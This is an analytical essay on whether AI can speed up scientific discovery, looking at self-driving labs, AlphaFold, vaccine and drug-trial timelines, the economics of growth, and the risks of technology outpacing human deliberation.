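Many scientists say they now produce ideas faster than they can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists reported that using AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as running experiments and collecting data, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

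Checking what the AI produces uses up some of the time it saves. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps a little over five. Mathematicians check a result by reading a proof, but Gamble (2026) points out in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that materials scientists often have to do the experiment.

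The survey has several weaknesses. Its scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users, and they judged their own bottlenecks from memory. Most of its authors work at Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI to scientists, and the rest are at MIT FutureTech and various universities. The seven-hour result favors Google's interests, though the growing backlog is less favorable. "Downstream" also covers more than laboratory work. According to Gamble, only about a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. The survey also didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, and a backlog of bad ones wouldn't slow research. Codreanu suspects that many are worth testing.

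Scientists can try to reduce the backlog of experiments by having machines run them, predicting results well enough to skip them, or getting answers from fewer or shorter trials.

### How a laboratory chooses its own experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. The robot Adam tested hypotheses about genes, but most self-driving laboratories today search for the recipe that gives the best result, such as the brightest material.

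Suppose the laboratory has already made and measured a few dozen recipes. A statistical model fitted to those measurements predicts how bright each untried recipe would be, and how far off the prediction might be. The software has to balance recipes that look good against recipes it knows little about. One common rule gives every recipe x a score,

$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where μ is the predicted brightness, σ is the uncertainty, and κ sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. Say the model predicts a brightness of 70 for one recipe, give or take 2. For a second it predicts 60, give or take 15, and for a third 40, give or take 5. With κ at 1, the scores are 72, 75 and 45, so the robots make the second recipe even though the first looks better. If it turns out to have a brightness of only 50, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes, and the first one probably comes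 next. With κ at zero, the software would always try its best guess and might never leave the region where it started.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a recent automated system from North Carolina State University and Brown University. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a lead-free nanomaterial brighter. Scientists chose the raw materials and the property to improve, and the software then varied the proportions of the ingredients, the temperature and the reaction time. Each reaction took place in a tiny droplet flowing through the apparatus.

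The software makes such a search practical by skipping nearly all the possible recipes. A recipe with five settings, each with ten possible values, has 100,000 versions, and even at six minutes each, a laboratory would need 417 days to try them all. Thought does replace experiments here, but only because similar recipes tend to give similar results.

Other laboratories report comparable speeds. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders, works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Radical AI can make and analyse more than 25 alloys in a day. But these figures count experiments or samples, and a customer can't tell from them how soon there will be a better battery.

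Lianhe Zaobao's *新科研设全新AI自动化实验室 加速研发先进材料* (2026) reports that a laboratory in Singapore developed a prototype hydrogen tank for cars in nine months instead of three to four years, and that the tank weighed half as much and lasted four times as long. On those figures, the whole project went about four to five times faster. The claim accompanied the launch of a programme with S$150 million in public funding, and the three to four years are presumably an estimate, since nobody developed the same tank by the slower method.

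Both kinds of figure can be right. Robots could make most of a project's work a hundred times faster, and the project could still take between a fifth and a quarter of its original time. According to the formula for a project with slow steps, this would happen if the steps the robots didn't speed up had taken about a fifth of the original time. The figures come from different laboratories, so this only illustrates how a hundredfold speedup at the bench can produce a much smaller speedup in developing a product.

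### Jams, spills and bad data

Self-driving laboratories break down often. In the A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop work overnight. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely, check the cameras and try to fix the problem. If one experiment in a hundred jammed the machinery, an overnight run of 120 would have about a 70% chance of stopping at least once.

Engineers are trying to make these repairs easier. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues built a system that lets a person clear a fault by operating the robot remotely (*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, 2026). *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory where AI agents run the experiments and the equipment recovers from known faults, but if the same unexpected fault occurs twice in a row, all work stops until a person steps in. One technician could look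 after many robots this way, so needing occasional help does not by itself keep a laboratory slow.

An unnoticed fault can do more harm. A pipetting robot will carry out a program even if it makes no biological sense, and *AEGIS* (2026) warns that errors can spoil a run without appearing in the robot's log. Suppose a robot adds too little of an ingredient, so that a recipe with a true brightness of 80 measures 20. The model then rates this recipe and similar ones as poor, and the search moves away from the best material. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) therefore recommends that laboratories record bad recipes, invalid measurements and machine failures as different outcomes.

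*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), which reviews work on materials such as gels, finds that automated laboratories fail more often because the software proposes experiments the equipment can't do than because its method of choosing them is poor. A mixture may clog the dispenser or set too early. Instruments also drift and chemicals age, so a model that was accurate may make wrong predictions a few days later.

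Language models could make such laboratories easier to use by letting chemists describe what they want instead of programming a robot. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built one such system, AutoLabs, and tested it on five experiments of increasing difficulty. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that AutoLabs's instructions loaded correctly every time for the first four and usually for the fifth. The robot could fully carry out only two of the five experiments. The trial covered one machine in one laboratory, but it suggests that writing the instructions is now easier than building equipment that can follow them.

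These are all engineering problems, and there is no obvious reason they should last. Ceder's team at the A-Lab once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so the robots could start it. Three years later, the laboratory runs overnight.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab is also the best-known example of a robot laboratory whose team claimed more than the evidence supported. In November 2023, the team reported in Nature that the laboratory had operated independently for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71%. Software predicted that the compounds would be stable, other software proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The laboratory then identified each product by X-ray diffraction, which uses the angles at which a powder scatters X-rays to work out how its atoms are arranged.

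The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded that the laboratory had probably discovered no new materials. Chemistry World's *New analysis raises doubts over autonomous lab’s materials ‘discoveries’* (2024) describes two main objections.

The first concerns the predictions. In many solids, two elements share the same positions in the crystal more or less at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. Disorder is hard to calculate, so the software gave every element its own fixed position. Palgrave says that two-thirds of the predicted compounds were ordered versions of materials already known in disordered form. If the robots mixed the ingredients and got the disordered form, they had made a known material.

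The other objection is to the X-ray analysis, which an AI system did automatically. Palgrave called its quality "very beginner" and said that the analysis had misidentified some products. The A-Lab's team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) responded about two years later, in *Author Correction*, to the concerns about both the identification of the structures and the claims of novelty.

Nobody disputes that the robots mixed and heated hundreds of samples. The mistakes were in deciding what to make and identifying what had been made, which both involve thinking. Two experts could find these mistakes by reading the data, without repeating the experiments. The case therefore gives some support to those who think judgement matters more than robots. It is a weaker guide to today's systems, because better software could learn about disorder. But a laboratory that works a hundred times as fast can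 also produce wrong claims that much faster, and chemists took years to sort out this one.

"Independent operation" also needs some qualification. *AI for Science in Space* notes that people still had to clean and restock the laboratory and deal with hardware faults. They also reground samples by hand and heated them to a higher temperature, which produced two target compounds that the automatic procedure had missed.

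### Work that robots can't yet do

James Zou, who develops AI systems for research at Stanford, told Hall that only a few kinds of experiment can be automated so far, "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that work with animals is much harder. Unlike a vial, which is always the same shape and stays where the robot put it, a mouse moves, can fall ill for reasons unrelated to the experiment, and needs someone to notice when it is suffering.

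Experiments that scientists do only a few times are also hard to automate, because setting up a robot can take more work than it saves. Suppose an engineer needs 80 hours to set up a robot for a procedure that takes a technician one hour. The robot then saves no labour until the eighty-first run. The setup is worthwhile for testing a thousand catalysts, but not for an assay that a laboratory needs five times and then changes. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, likewise finds closed-loop laboratories most useful where the samples, procedures and instruments are standard, and much less useful for field work, unique observations and large shared facilities.

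A general-purpose robot that could learn a new procedure by watching it would remove much of this set-up cost. Until someone builds one, an AI system could tell people what to do instead, as Amodei suggests and MacAskill and Moorhouse do too. That would work best if good instructions could make up for a lack of bench skill. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Beginners who could use AI models were not significantly more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than beginners who had only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, so the result may not apply to current ones. Trained technicians may also get much more out of the same advice than beginners do.

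### Why AlphaFold could replace so many experiments

AlphaFold is the best evidence that a prediction can replace an experiment. To find a protein's shape by X-ray crystallography, researchers have to produce the protein, purify it and get it to crystallize, which can take months or years and sometimes fails. CASP is a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. For about two-thirds of the proteins in the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's predictions were roughly as accurate as experiments. Google DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predicted structures.

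Protein structure was unusually well suited to prediction for three reasons. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so the program's input contains most of the information it needs. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to match, so positions that change together across species are probably close together in the folded protein. And CASP had given researchers a blind test of their methods every two years since 1994, so they could tell whether their predictions were improving.

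Most importantly, biologists had already been doing the experiments for half a century. They have collected protein structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971, and AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 of them. At $100,000 each, a commonly used estimate, determining those structures again would cost $17 billion. AlphaFold depended on these experiments to predict the results of similar ones.

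Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the same pattern elsewhere, with the clearest breakthroughs so far coming in fields that already had good collections of data rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models. If that continues, a field may need years of standardised experiments before it can produce something like AlphaFold. Self-driving laboratories could help to run those experiments. Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University has proposed linking such laboratories so that each can learn from the others' results, which would also save them from repeating work.

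Even for proteins, prediction has not ended the need for experiments. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even some predictions with very high confidence scores had parts in the wrong place. They describe the predictions as "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experimental structure determination but do not replace it. An error the width of an atom can matter to a drug designer studying a small pocket on a protein's surface. For many other purposes a roughly correct shape is enough, and a biologist who would once have spent a year crystallizing a protein can start from the prediction.

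### Predicting what a cell will do

A protein's shape is only a small part of what biologists want to know. To skip an experiment on cells, they would need to predict how a whole cell responds when a drug blocks one of its proteins.

*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr et al., 2012) describes a simulation of an entire bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*. The researchers chose it because it has only 525 genes, about a fortieth as many as a human cell, and they used more than 900 publications to build the model. When they switched off each gene in turn, the model correctly predicted whether the bacterium could live without it 79% of the time. The result was impressive, but a laboratory relying on the model would have been wrong about roughly one gene in five in one of the simplest cells known.

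More recent models learn from measurements of gene activity in millions of cells instead of having the chemistry built in by hand. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested how well several of them predict the effects of altering two genes at once. None did better than a simple rule that adds up the effects of altering each gene separately. For example, if altering gene A raises the activity of a third gene by one unit and altering gene B raises it by two, the rule predicts a rise of three when both are altered.

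The simple rule misses the cases that matter most, where two changes together do something that neither does alone. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and each pair may behave differently in different types of cell. Experiments have covered a tiny fraction of these pairs. In 2025 the field was much further from an equivalent of AlphaFold than you might guess from the number of published models. Newer models may already do better, and this test doesn't show that cells are unpredictable.

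Cells are also harder to predict than proteins. A protein usually has one main shape, while a cell's response depends on its history, its neighbours and the dose. No single measurement of a cell is comparable to a protein structure, so laboratories collect data in ways that are hard to combine. Companies and research institutes can address both problems by paying for large sets of uniform measurements.

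*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out two limits that more data of the usual kind would not remove. Records of past events, such as patients' health records, show which things go together but not which cause which. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records may show that people who take it die sooner even if it helps them. Simulations can test causes, but they simplify the world, so an AI agent looking for the best design may find one that exploits the simplification and fails in reality.

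Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to filter candidates before an experiment, not to replace the experiment. If half of all candidates that reach a laboratory are hopeless, and a simulation can remove nine in ten of those without losing any good ones, the laboratory has to test only 55 of every 100. How much more a filter can do depends on the simulation's predictive validity, as with any other test of a drug.

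### What was fast about the COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the usual example of fast medical research, and Moderna's is the clearest case because it took only two days to design. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and by 13 January Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had chosen the vaccine's sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, on 18 December.

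| What happened | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing a trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials of safety and dose, before the large trial | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the final analysis | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| Authorisation | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

If a machine had designed the vaccine instantly, the process would have taken 340 days instead of 342. The two-day design also depended on years of earlier experiments. Researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had already worked out how to hold its spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise, and others had spent decades learning how to get mRNA into cells safely. As with AlphaFold, a large number of past results had made a new one easy to get.

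New vaccines had usually taken about ten years, and the previous record, for mumps, was four. Companies saved most of this time by running steps in parallel and removing the waits between them. Moderna tested its vaccine in animals and people at the same time, and began a second trial in May while the first was still running. Governments paid manufacturers to make millions of doses before the large trials had shown whether the vaccines worked, although the doses would have been worthless if the trials had failed.

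The epidemic shortened the large trial. About 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch COVID. By the final analysis 196 had fallen ill, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine had prevented about 94% of cases. If the virus had been half as common, the same trial would have needed about twice as long or twice as many volunteers. For a rare disease, it may not be possible to extend the trial or recruit more volunteers in this way.

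Researchers could have got an answer sooner by running a challenge trial, which means deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. Such a trial needs far fewer people and takes weeks, but it would have told them less about older and sicker people, who were most at risk and whom no one could ethically infect. A society that wanted the fastest possible trials would have to accept more risk, and greater intelligence would not remove the need to make that decision.

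For some diseases, developing a vaccine takes much longer than a year. Scientists have known the genetic sequence of HIV since 1985 and have tested many vaccines against it, but none has worked well enough to use. The slow part has been finding a good idea for a vaccine, so more intelligence might help more than faster trials would.

### How AI-designed drugs do in trials

If AI found better drugs, fewer trials would fail, and researchers would spend less time per approved medicine. New drugs go through three phases of trials. Phase I tests safety, usually in a few dozen people. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in a large group.

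*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counts the results up to the end of 2023. The industry group BIO's success rates for all drugs between 2011 and 2020 serve as a comparison.

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs | All drugs, 2011 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% |
| III | too few to count | 58% |

The Phase I result is encouraging even with so few drugs. The usual statistical calculation gives a range of 68% to 97% for the true success rate, and even the low end is above the ordinary rate. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. But part of the difference might come from companies' choices, since a young company with one important product may pick a well-understood target and a safe kind of molecule.

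The Phase II figure is based on only ten drugs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Yet Phase II is where most drugs fail, usually because they don't work, and where better predictions of biology would make the greatest difference.

If both figures held and the later steps stayed as they are, about 18% of the drugs that entered trials would reach patients, more than double the current 8%. If only the Phase I figure held, the share would be 13%. Higher success rates would not make individual trials shorter.

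Trials reported since then have had mixed results. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and to design a drug, rentosertib, against it. In a Phase II trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while those on placebo had lost about 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so it served mainly to check safety and justify a larger trial. In the same year, Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its leading drug, a treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, after early signs of benefit disappeared in longer follow-up.

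The most advanced case is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug now owned by Takeda, which reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Its designers used machine learning together with software that calculates the physics of how molecules bind, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. Isomorphic Labs, a company that grew out of Google DeepMind, had 17 candidate molecules under development in October 2026, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. These candidates are worth watching because they come from the people who built AlphaFold, but being in development is not yet evidence that they work.

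There could also be too few patients to test a larger supply of good candidates. Tomašev and colleagues note that trials already stop early or run late because too few people volunteer, and that more personalised treatments would divide patients into smaller groups. If 12,000 patients with a disease are willing to join a trial and each trial needs 600, there are enough for 20 trials. If AI finds that the disease is really ten equally common diseases, each has 1,200 willing patients, enough for two trials.

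But a drug aimed at the right subtype should also work better. If its effect is twice as large, a trial needs only a quarter as many patients, or 150, and each subtype has enough patients for eight trials. Dividing patients into subtypes therefore speeds up research if it makes drugs much more effective, and slows it down if the improvement is small.

### How much each field could speed up

Testing an idea takes far longer in some fields than in others. The speed-ups below are rough estimates of what better and cheaper thinking could achieve with current testing methods.

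| Field | Time a decisive test takes | Possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | seconds to days | very large, until people have to read the results |
| AI research | hours to months | perhaps 10, if chips are the limit |
| Chemistry and materials | minutes to weeks | 4 to 5 for a project, more for one experiment |
| Cell biology | days to weeks | 1.5, and several times that with robots and parallel work |
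| New drugs | 7 to 8 years | 1.7, or 3.3 if trials take half as long |
| Particle physics | years, or decades for a new accelerator | close to 1 where new data are needed |
| Preventing diseases of old age | decades | close to 1 without a reliable early sign |

Fields that need only a computer are already advancing. DeBardeleben cites a public table of the largest known networks, by number of points, in which each point has a limited number of links and no two points are far apart. Between January and 7 October 2026, people replaced records in the table 192 times, changing 80 of its 126 entries. Earlier reporting was incomplete, and nobody has shown that AI caused the rise, but progress might look like this in a field without a laboratory bottleneck.

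The figure of 10 for AI research is Aschenbrenner's guess. The figure for materials comes from the Singapore tank and rests on a single claim by the tank's makers. If one round of work in cell biology takes a week of thinking, a week to get new DNA into cells and a week to grow them, instant thinking would cut it from three weeks to two. Robots and parallel experiments could do much more, as Adam did with yeast, but growing the cells would still take a week.

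If a drug needs five years of laboratory work and then the seven to eight years that Amodei gives for trials and approval, it takes about 12.5 years in total. If machines did the laboratory work instantly, the drug would arrive in 7.5 years, which is 1.7 times as fast. Halving the time for trials and approval as well would make it 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require the whole process to take fifteen months, about four months longer than Moderna needed during an epidemic, with governments paying for everything in advance.

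A field can move up the table if somebody finds a quicker test. A reliable blood test for Alzheimer's, for example, could turn a twenty-year prevention trial into one of two or three years. Researchers could check the test's predictions without waiting twenty years if they found old blood samples from people whose later health is known.

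## Would faster discovery change the course of history?

Suppose machines do make discoveries many times faster than people can. Whether this would change history more than any earlier development depends on how one measures the change, and writers use at least four measures, often without saying which they mean. They include economic growth (how fast output per person rises), human welfare (how long and how well people live), irreversible change (change that later generations couldn't undo), and danger (the chance of a catastrophe, such as a war that kills a large share of humanity).

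Automated science could matter a great deal even if it did not raise economic growth much. A vaccine that ended malaria would save hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them young children in Africa. It would barely change the growth rate of the world economy, because the countries that suffer most from malaria produce a small share of the world's output. A cure for Alzheimer's might even lower output per person, since most of the people it saved would be retired. The hydrogen bomb did little for growth, but it greatly increased the number of people a war could kill.

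### Why electric power was slow to change factories

Of the four measures, growth requires the most people to change what they do. Electric power is the usual example. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that electric motors still drove less than 5% of factory machinery around 1900 and took about two more decades to reach half. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes about thirty years in which American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, the difference was more than 5% a year.

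The main obstacle to gaining from electric motors was the factory building, not the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts, which left the layout much as it was. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Without the heavy shafts, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. A change in one department also no longer stopped the whole plant. But owners usually needed a new building to get these benefits, and replacing an old one that still worked didn't pay.

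Other things had to change as well. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because utilities escaped regulation by individual towns and could build regional networks. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the war and the laws that followed it. Industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to other prices, and firms began to hire more carefully and keep their workers longer. David and Wright think this combination, rather than electricity alone, produced the surge of the 1920s. A better motor in 1900 would probably not have brought the surge forward by much.

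*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that many of the great inventions of the last 150 years also automated parts of research, for instance through better scientific instruments. Yet growth in the United States stayed fairly steady for most of the twentieth century. This is some evidence that a technology can speed up research without speeding up growth, though none of those inventions could do a scientist's whole job.

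### Whether AI would spread any faster

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They describe this as the median outcome they expect and attach no probability to it. They argue that AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications each advance at their own pace. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. The two count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

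Slow adoption by itself delays the effects of faster discovery but doesn't reduce them. Suppose factories keep each machine for 20 years and replace a twentieth of their machines every year. The average machine is then ten years old, so the average factory is about ten years behind the best technology. If research becomes ten times as fast, a firm that replaces a machine can skip all the models that came out since it bought the old one. After 20 years, when all the old machines have been replaced, productivity in the whole industry grows as fast as the best technology improves. The delay means that factories wouldn't see a century of progress within a decade, but it doesn't prevent the transformation.

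Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument, that slow adoption also slows invention. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that in their account, inventors and product designers can make progress only with feedback from the people who adopt their products and reorganise their work around them. Its example is Waymo's self-driving cars, whose development goes back 20 years. If the designers of the fifth model need to know how the fourth failed on real streets, they can't skip the fourth. This seems right for cars, hospitals and ways of running a company, but it applies much less to a mathematical proof or a new alloy, which researchers can test by themselves.

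AI also has some advantages over electricity. People can use it through computers and networks they already have, and Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. AI's discoveries would not automatically share these advantages, since a new battery invented by AI, for example, would still need a factory to make it.

Another reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor are answering the wrong question. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and slow adoption doesn't rule that out. Electricity took about forty years to reach half of factory machinery, but it transformed work and homes. Karnofsky's standard, a transition comparable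 to the Industrial Revolution, has no time limit either, so AI could meet it and still be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

### Whether research is where the gains are

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to make growth much faster, perhaps ten times as fast as today, but doubt that research will be the main cause. They estimate that research accounted for roughly a fifth of the growth in US output per hour of work between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year, of which private firms' research contributed 0.2 percentage points and public research, by their estimate, about the same. Around half of the growth came from workers having more capital to work with, and much of the rest came from better management, practice, and the spread of existing knowledge.

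They add that Americans spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. If machines could do both, the ordinary work would be worth far more than the research. The economist Paul Krugman gives this view some support by noting that radical new technologies did not drive the great productivity boom after the Second World War.

A fifth is probably too low, though. Firms buy more equipment partly because research has made it worth buying. Without new technology, each extra machine would add less than the one before, and investment would eventually stop raising output per worker. In the standard growth model, if the owners of capital receive a third of all income, each 1% of technological progress eventually raises output per worker by 1.5%. This raises the contribution of research from 0.4 points to 0.6, which is still just under a third of growth.

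These figures also give a rough idea of what automating science alone could do. If research contributed ten times as much as it does now, output per hour would grow by 5.5% a year, or by about 7% once investment had caught up. At 5.5%, output per hour doubles every 13 years instead of every 37. Erdil and Barnett similarly say that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Such growth would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is far below the 30% a year often used to define explosive growth.

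Erdil and Barnett also argue that people will live through several waves of automation before science takes off. They went through 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only six could be done by abstract reasoning alone. Among the five most important tasks, only one could. The others included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. By the time machines can do all of this, they argue, machines will also be able to do most other jobs.

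These labels are their own guesses, and people could do the physical tasks by following a machine's instructions, as Amodei suggests. But if Erdil and Barnett are right about the order, automated science would be only one part of a larger change.

The comparison also leaves out most of what medical research is for, because economic statistics barely record the value of ten more years of healthy life. A few medical discoveries could therefore do more for human welfare than automating every office, although each would first have to pass clinical trials.

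New discoveries may also improve welfare less than earlier ones did. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes the economist Robert Gordon's argument that improvements which change daily life as much as electric lighting and running water did in the last century are now harder to achieve. Once a house has running water, that gain can't be repeated. But medicine still has large gains left, because most people die of diseases that nobody can cure.

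### More code without more use

Programmers have already greatly sped up one step of their work, so software offers some evidence about what happens to the later steps. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers and counted their "commits" (saved changes to a program). Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative effect reached 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

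The later steps gained much less. Projects rose by 50% and finished releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. MIT Sloan reports that downloads and user reviews did not rise to match the releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop from code to releases to a weak link, the steps in between that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of only 0.25. If AI and people have equal weights in the formula from the economists' section, this elasticity means that no amount of AI could raise output by more than 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result suggests that even much faster coding might add few further releases until something else changes.

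Scientists, like software developers, produce drafts and ideas faster than anyone can finish or check them. But a new app mostly competes with other apps for the same hours of attention, so a thousand new ones may leave total use unchanged, whereas a drug that cures a previously incurable disease already has patients waiting for it. Total downloads also don't measure whether apps got better, and they leave out the many useful programs that never appear in an app store.

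Averages are misleading in science for a similar reason. If 999 out of 1,000 additional papers go unread and the last one leads to something like CRISPR, the papers are worth a great deal in total even though the average one is nearly worthless. So the software figures are good evidence that output can grow much faster than use, but weak evidence about the value of the best discoveries. Software is otherwise an easier case than science, because copying a program costs almost nothing and most apps don't need a regulator's approval.

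### Factories that build factories

If the supply of factories and workers limits the use of discoveries, machines that could build factories and do the workers' jobs would remove much of that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an industrial explosion of this kind to follow the explosion in research.

Besides estimating how soon a single robot would pay for itself, they give an example with whole factories. A new high-tech factory takes about one to three years to build, though Tesla's in Shanghai took ten months. Suppose automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years, and three-quarters of them do this while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

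That is a growth rate of 32% a year, but at first it applies only to the automated factories. If they start as 1% of industry and the rest grows by 3% a year, they would take about 18 years to become half of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect outside investors to speed this up, because the returns would be so high. They also expect robots to get cheaper as firms make more of them, as solar panels did. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total installed. At that rate, a 100,000-fold increase in the number of robots ever built would cut their price by 97.5%.

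Materials could run short. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using solar power to raise the world's energy use a hundredfold would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the 6.6 billion tons in known deposits and those geologists think remain to be found. They suggest that miners could extract copper from much poorer rock, or engineers could replace it with other materials. This seems possible but would require new technology and a lot of energy.

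The industrial explosion is a good answer to the claim that adoption must always be slow. Factories electrified slowly largely because replacing an old plant that still worked didn't pay, and it would pay sooner if robots made new plants cheap. MacAskill and Moorhouse also agree with Erdil and Barnett that the fastest growth comes from automating ordinary physical work. They differ mainly on whether automated research has to come first. On either view, growth depends on robots that can do nearly all skilled manual work, and faster discovery contributes mainly if it produces them.

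### Faster technology and the same speed of deliberation

A society could also change permanently, or destroy itself, without growing rich first. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if every process in history went ten times as fast, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. But faster research would not make people think, talk, learn or hold elections faster. They call this asymmetric acceleration. It would be as if the technology of the last century had arrived on schedule while everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

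They apply this tenfold speedup to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Its thirteen days would shrink to 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, the course they took would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

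The example doesn't quite fit the argument. The crisis lasted thirteen days because of how fast ships sailed, messages travelled and leaders decided, and faster research would not in itself have sped up any of these. Some technologies do reduce the time available for decisions, as missiles did by cutting the warning of a nuclear attack from hours to minutes. More often, though, asymmetric acceleration means that people take as long as before to decide while the technology they are discussing changes.

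If discovery sped up, weapons could advance further before governments agreed on how to control them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb. If technology had advanced ten times as fast and the treaty had still taken 23 years, governments would have faced what would otherwise have been 230 years' worth of new weapons before signing it.

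Institutions can sometimes hurry, as drug regulators did during the COVID pandemic, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help people make decisions. They don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall. Some technologies would also reduce the danger, such as ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air, or better protective equipment. But people would have to deploy these before a new threat arrived, and deployment is one of the slow steps.

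Some changes could also become hard to reverse. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders or change sides. Replacing them with machines that always obeyed would remove this weakness, and the machines would not grow old. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a regime could last for an extremely long time. It would not need a growing economy, but it would need enough reliable robots and software to run an army and a police force, and would have to protect them from sabotage and foreign attack.

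### Whether a weapon needs fewer steps

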